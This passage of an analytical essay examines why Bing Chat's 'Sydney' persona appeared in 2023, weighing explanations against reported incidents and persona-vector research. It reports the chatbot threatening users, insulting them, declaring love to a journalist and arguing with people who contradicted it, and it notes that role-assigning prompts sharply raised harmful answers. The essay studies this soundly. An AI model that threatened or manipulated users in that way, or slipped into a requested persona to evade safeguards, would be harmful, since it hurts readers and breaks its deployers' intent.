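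A later post, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, separates the effect from the conjecture about long conversations and from the claim that RLHF may make chatbots worse. The effect could be real even if both of those claims are false. If Gwern was right that Bing had received hardly any RLHF, Bing is also poor evidence for the claim about RLHF.

### Fetching articles about Sydney

Bing's model received search results as part of its context. If a user typed "Sydney" and Bing searched for the name, the results could give the model a description of the persona just before it replied.

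This would explain how a short question could have a large effect, as when Marvin von Hagen asked about himself and Bing found his tweet. It would not explain Deepa Gupta's November 2022 exchange, if genuine, because there was no press coverage of Sydney to find then.

If the cues worked through retrieval, they should have become more effective during the spring, as more people wrote about Sydney and Bing could find the story more easily. A link made in training should instead have weakened as Microsoft replaced or retrained its models.

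Search could also suppress the persona, as Thompson had found. In February, Microsoft was planning to quadruple the search material it gave the model, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. More text about cinema times or rakes would have made Sydney less likely to appear, unless the search was about Sydney.

### A default that the restrictions hid

Many people who wanted Sydney back assumed that it was Bing Chat's real character and that Microsoft had covered it up. In tweets that Stratechery reproduced, Janus offered a more careful version, guessing that a model has several distinct "basins", or stable characters it can settle into, and that Sydney was one of them.

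Microsoft's first-week review and Thompson's many failed attempts suggest that ordinary users did not often meet Sydney before 17 February, as they should have if it had been the default. The evidence fits better with a character that was easy to bring out than with one that was always present beneath Bing's usual replies.

Researchers have since measured something close to this in other models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some directions in those numbers correspond to character traits. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), earlier work by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic showed that these directions, called "persona vectors", can control a model's traits and that training can push the model along them, often in unexpected ways.

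Lu and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as jester, oracle and consultant. For each model, they averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the model's normal assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and it measures how close a reply is to the normal assistant.

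Changing the activations along this direction changed who the model claimed to be. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. When the researchers steered its activations away from the assistant persona, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering further often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

The researchers also ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant persona during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that moved them furthest included complaints that the model was still hedging and demands that it describe its inner experience. Roose had asked Bing for much the same thing. This suggests that Microsoft's ban on talk about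 Bing itself targeted the right kind of conversation.

The latest user message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position, although what a user types also depends on the conversation so far. If Bing worked the same way, a single message could have drawn out a persona, and a cap on turns would have been only a partial defence.

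These results support the idea that training ties a model loosely to its normal character. They give less support to the idea that one particular character is hidden behind it. When moved away from the assistant persona, Qwen tended to invent human biographies, Gemma preferred non-human identities, and Llama produced both about equally. None of these models was Bing, and the researchers did not test the name Sydney. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on the original Bing model because they don't have access to its activations.

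### What each explanation predicts

Nearly all the explanations imply that a pasted transcript would bring the persona back. They differ more on whether the name alone would be enough and on what happens with web search switched off.

| Explanation | Bare name | Pasted rules | Pasted transcript | Web search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Little effect | The name and a formal tone | Strong effect | No change |
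| Training link | Persona appears | Persona appears, because the rules repeat the name | Persona appears, but less strongly under another name | No change |
| Requested role | Little effect unless the model knows the story | A polite, secretive search assistant | A good imitation, as with any other character | No change |
| Retrieval | Persona appears if Bing finds articles about it | Persona appears if the rules prompt a search | Articles add to the transcript's effect | The name loses its effect |
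| Hidden default | Persona appears, but would also appear without the name | No special effect | Sydney's traits appear even if the excerpt lacks them | No change, or a stronger persona |

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these cues on Bing, so the known cases have to serve instead:

| Observation | Fits best | Fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta's hostile exchange, November 2022 | Training link, hidden default | Retrieval of news about Sydney |
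| Von Hagen's threats after a question about himself | Retrieval | Requested role |
| Thompson's searches restoring the ordinary Bing | Continuation | Hidden default |
| al4fred's summary continuing a chat without Sydney | Continuation | None clearly |
| The insult to the Stadia user | Hidden default, weakly | Continuation, requested role |
| The proposal of marriage on Giardina's page | Requested role, retrieval, hidden default | None clearly |
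| Later models becoming guarded under the leaked rules | Continuation, requested role | Training link |
| Sydney-like sentences from a later model given only the name | Training link, formed by later training text | Retrieval |

The last two rows come from the fable experiment and concern different models, most of which had read about Sydney in training.

### Why the bare name had no clean test

After 17 February, a polite refusal could mean that a classifier had blocked the user's message, the model had followed the metaprompt, or the output filter had replaced a reply in Sydney's voice.

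Tom's Hardware found that Bing Chat gave its stock refusal to continue when asked "Who is Sydney?", but also when asked "How are you?" and "What is Bing Chat?", which means the name Sydney was not the only trigger.

Even a large number of trials would not have solved the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without the name, the model writes in Sydney's voice in 10% of replies and the filter removes half of them, so users see Sydney 5% of the time. With the name, the model writes in Sydney's voice in 40% of replies, but the filter is stricter and removes 95% of them, so users see Sydney only 2% of the time. Users would conclude that the name makes the persona less likely, although it makes the model four times as likely to write in Sydney's voice.

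Even a screen recording could not capture a reply that the filter removed before display, or show what the model would have written if a classifier had not intervened. Only Microsoft, with records of the unfiltered replies, could have measured how the name "Sydney" affected the model's replies.

### Whether a requested persona counts as misbehaviour

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected examples of Bing's hostility in February 2023 and called the chatbot misaligned, meaning that it did not behave as Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. By that standard, even an insincere threat counts as misaligned, because Microsoft did not want its search engine to threaten customers. Hubinger was surprised by how poor the fine-tuning seemed, since many of the failures were new or worse than ChatGPT's. He also worried that such behaviour might be harder to remove from larger models.

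One objection was that people were taking Bing's words too literally. A model can write that it is thinking about killing someone without actually thinking about it, just as an actor can say the line in a play. On this view, evidence of hostility would have to come from the model's actions.

One reader proposed a test along those lines, in which the user would tell Bing that seeing a certain actor's name would put the user's life in danger, then start an argument about prompt injection. A hostile chatbot could "attack" by writing the name. Another reader tried roughly this in about five conversations. Bing became annoyed, sometimes angry, and ended most of them, but it never wrote the name. That is too few conversations to establish much, but in these the angry tone did not lead to a harmful act that was easily available.

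Shanahan and colleagues reject the idea that a user who draws out threats has exposed the model's real self. With a chatbot, they write, "it is role-play all the way down", so the helpful assistant is a role too. Their argument concerns base models, which have had no feedback training, and they say it is unclear how far it holds for models that have. The argument is also less reassuring than it may seem, because if every character is a role, what matters is which roles a system takes on and how easily.

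The Roose conversation shows how hard it can be to say who started the role-play. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, read the transcript as literary scholars and find that Roose "plays along" for much of it. Bing began formally and changed its tone after Roose asked several questions that assumed it had feelings. When Bing said it had been trained by Alice, Bob and Carol, stock names in textbook examples, Roose asked for their surnames. He later gave Bing a familiar science fiction plot by suggesting that its makers feared it would become too powerful and betray them.

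According to Roine and colleagues, Kevin Roose first seemed to resist when Bing declared its love for him, just after he had said he trusted and liked it. He had helped create the emotional mood, but he could not easily change the subject.

Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots keep people engaged by affirming whatever they say. That describes the first part of the conversation well, but not the chatbot telling a married man that he was unhappy with his wife, or arguing with users about what year it was.

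Another reader of Hubinger's post distinguished between programming a character and provoking one. To make ChatGPT threaten somebody, a user generally had to describe a villain and ask ChatGPT to play it. Bing could become threatening when a user merely contradicted it or mentioned prompt injection, and it reacted in a consistent style that the user had not specified. If the same message gets a calm reply from one chatbot and a threat from another, the user's wording cannot fully explain the difference.

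Most of the February incidents differ from the later revivals in this respect. The person who asked about cinema times had not asked for a persona, so the exchange is evidence of how Bing behaved in ordinary use. Giardina asked for Sydney by name, so his results show little about how often Bing would have behaved that way unasked. Roose's conversation falls between these two cases.

Whether the persona was role-play matters less for harm. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot can send email or move money, a user who loses money gains little from learning that it was only playing a part. Tests by Lu and colleagues also show that assigning a model a role can make it give harmful answers more often. Without a role, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of a set of dangerous questions. With prompts that assigned them a suitable character, they did so for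 between 65.3% and 88.5%.

Bing in early 2023 could do little beyond searching and writing, so any harm had to come mainly from how its words affected the reader. Someone who had deliberately called up Sydney was better prepared for a declaration of love than someone looking for a film. But people can also encounter a persona that someone else requested, as the visitors targeted in the "Social Engineer" demonstration of March 2023 would have.
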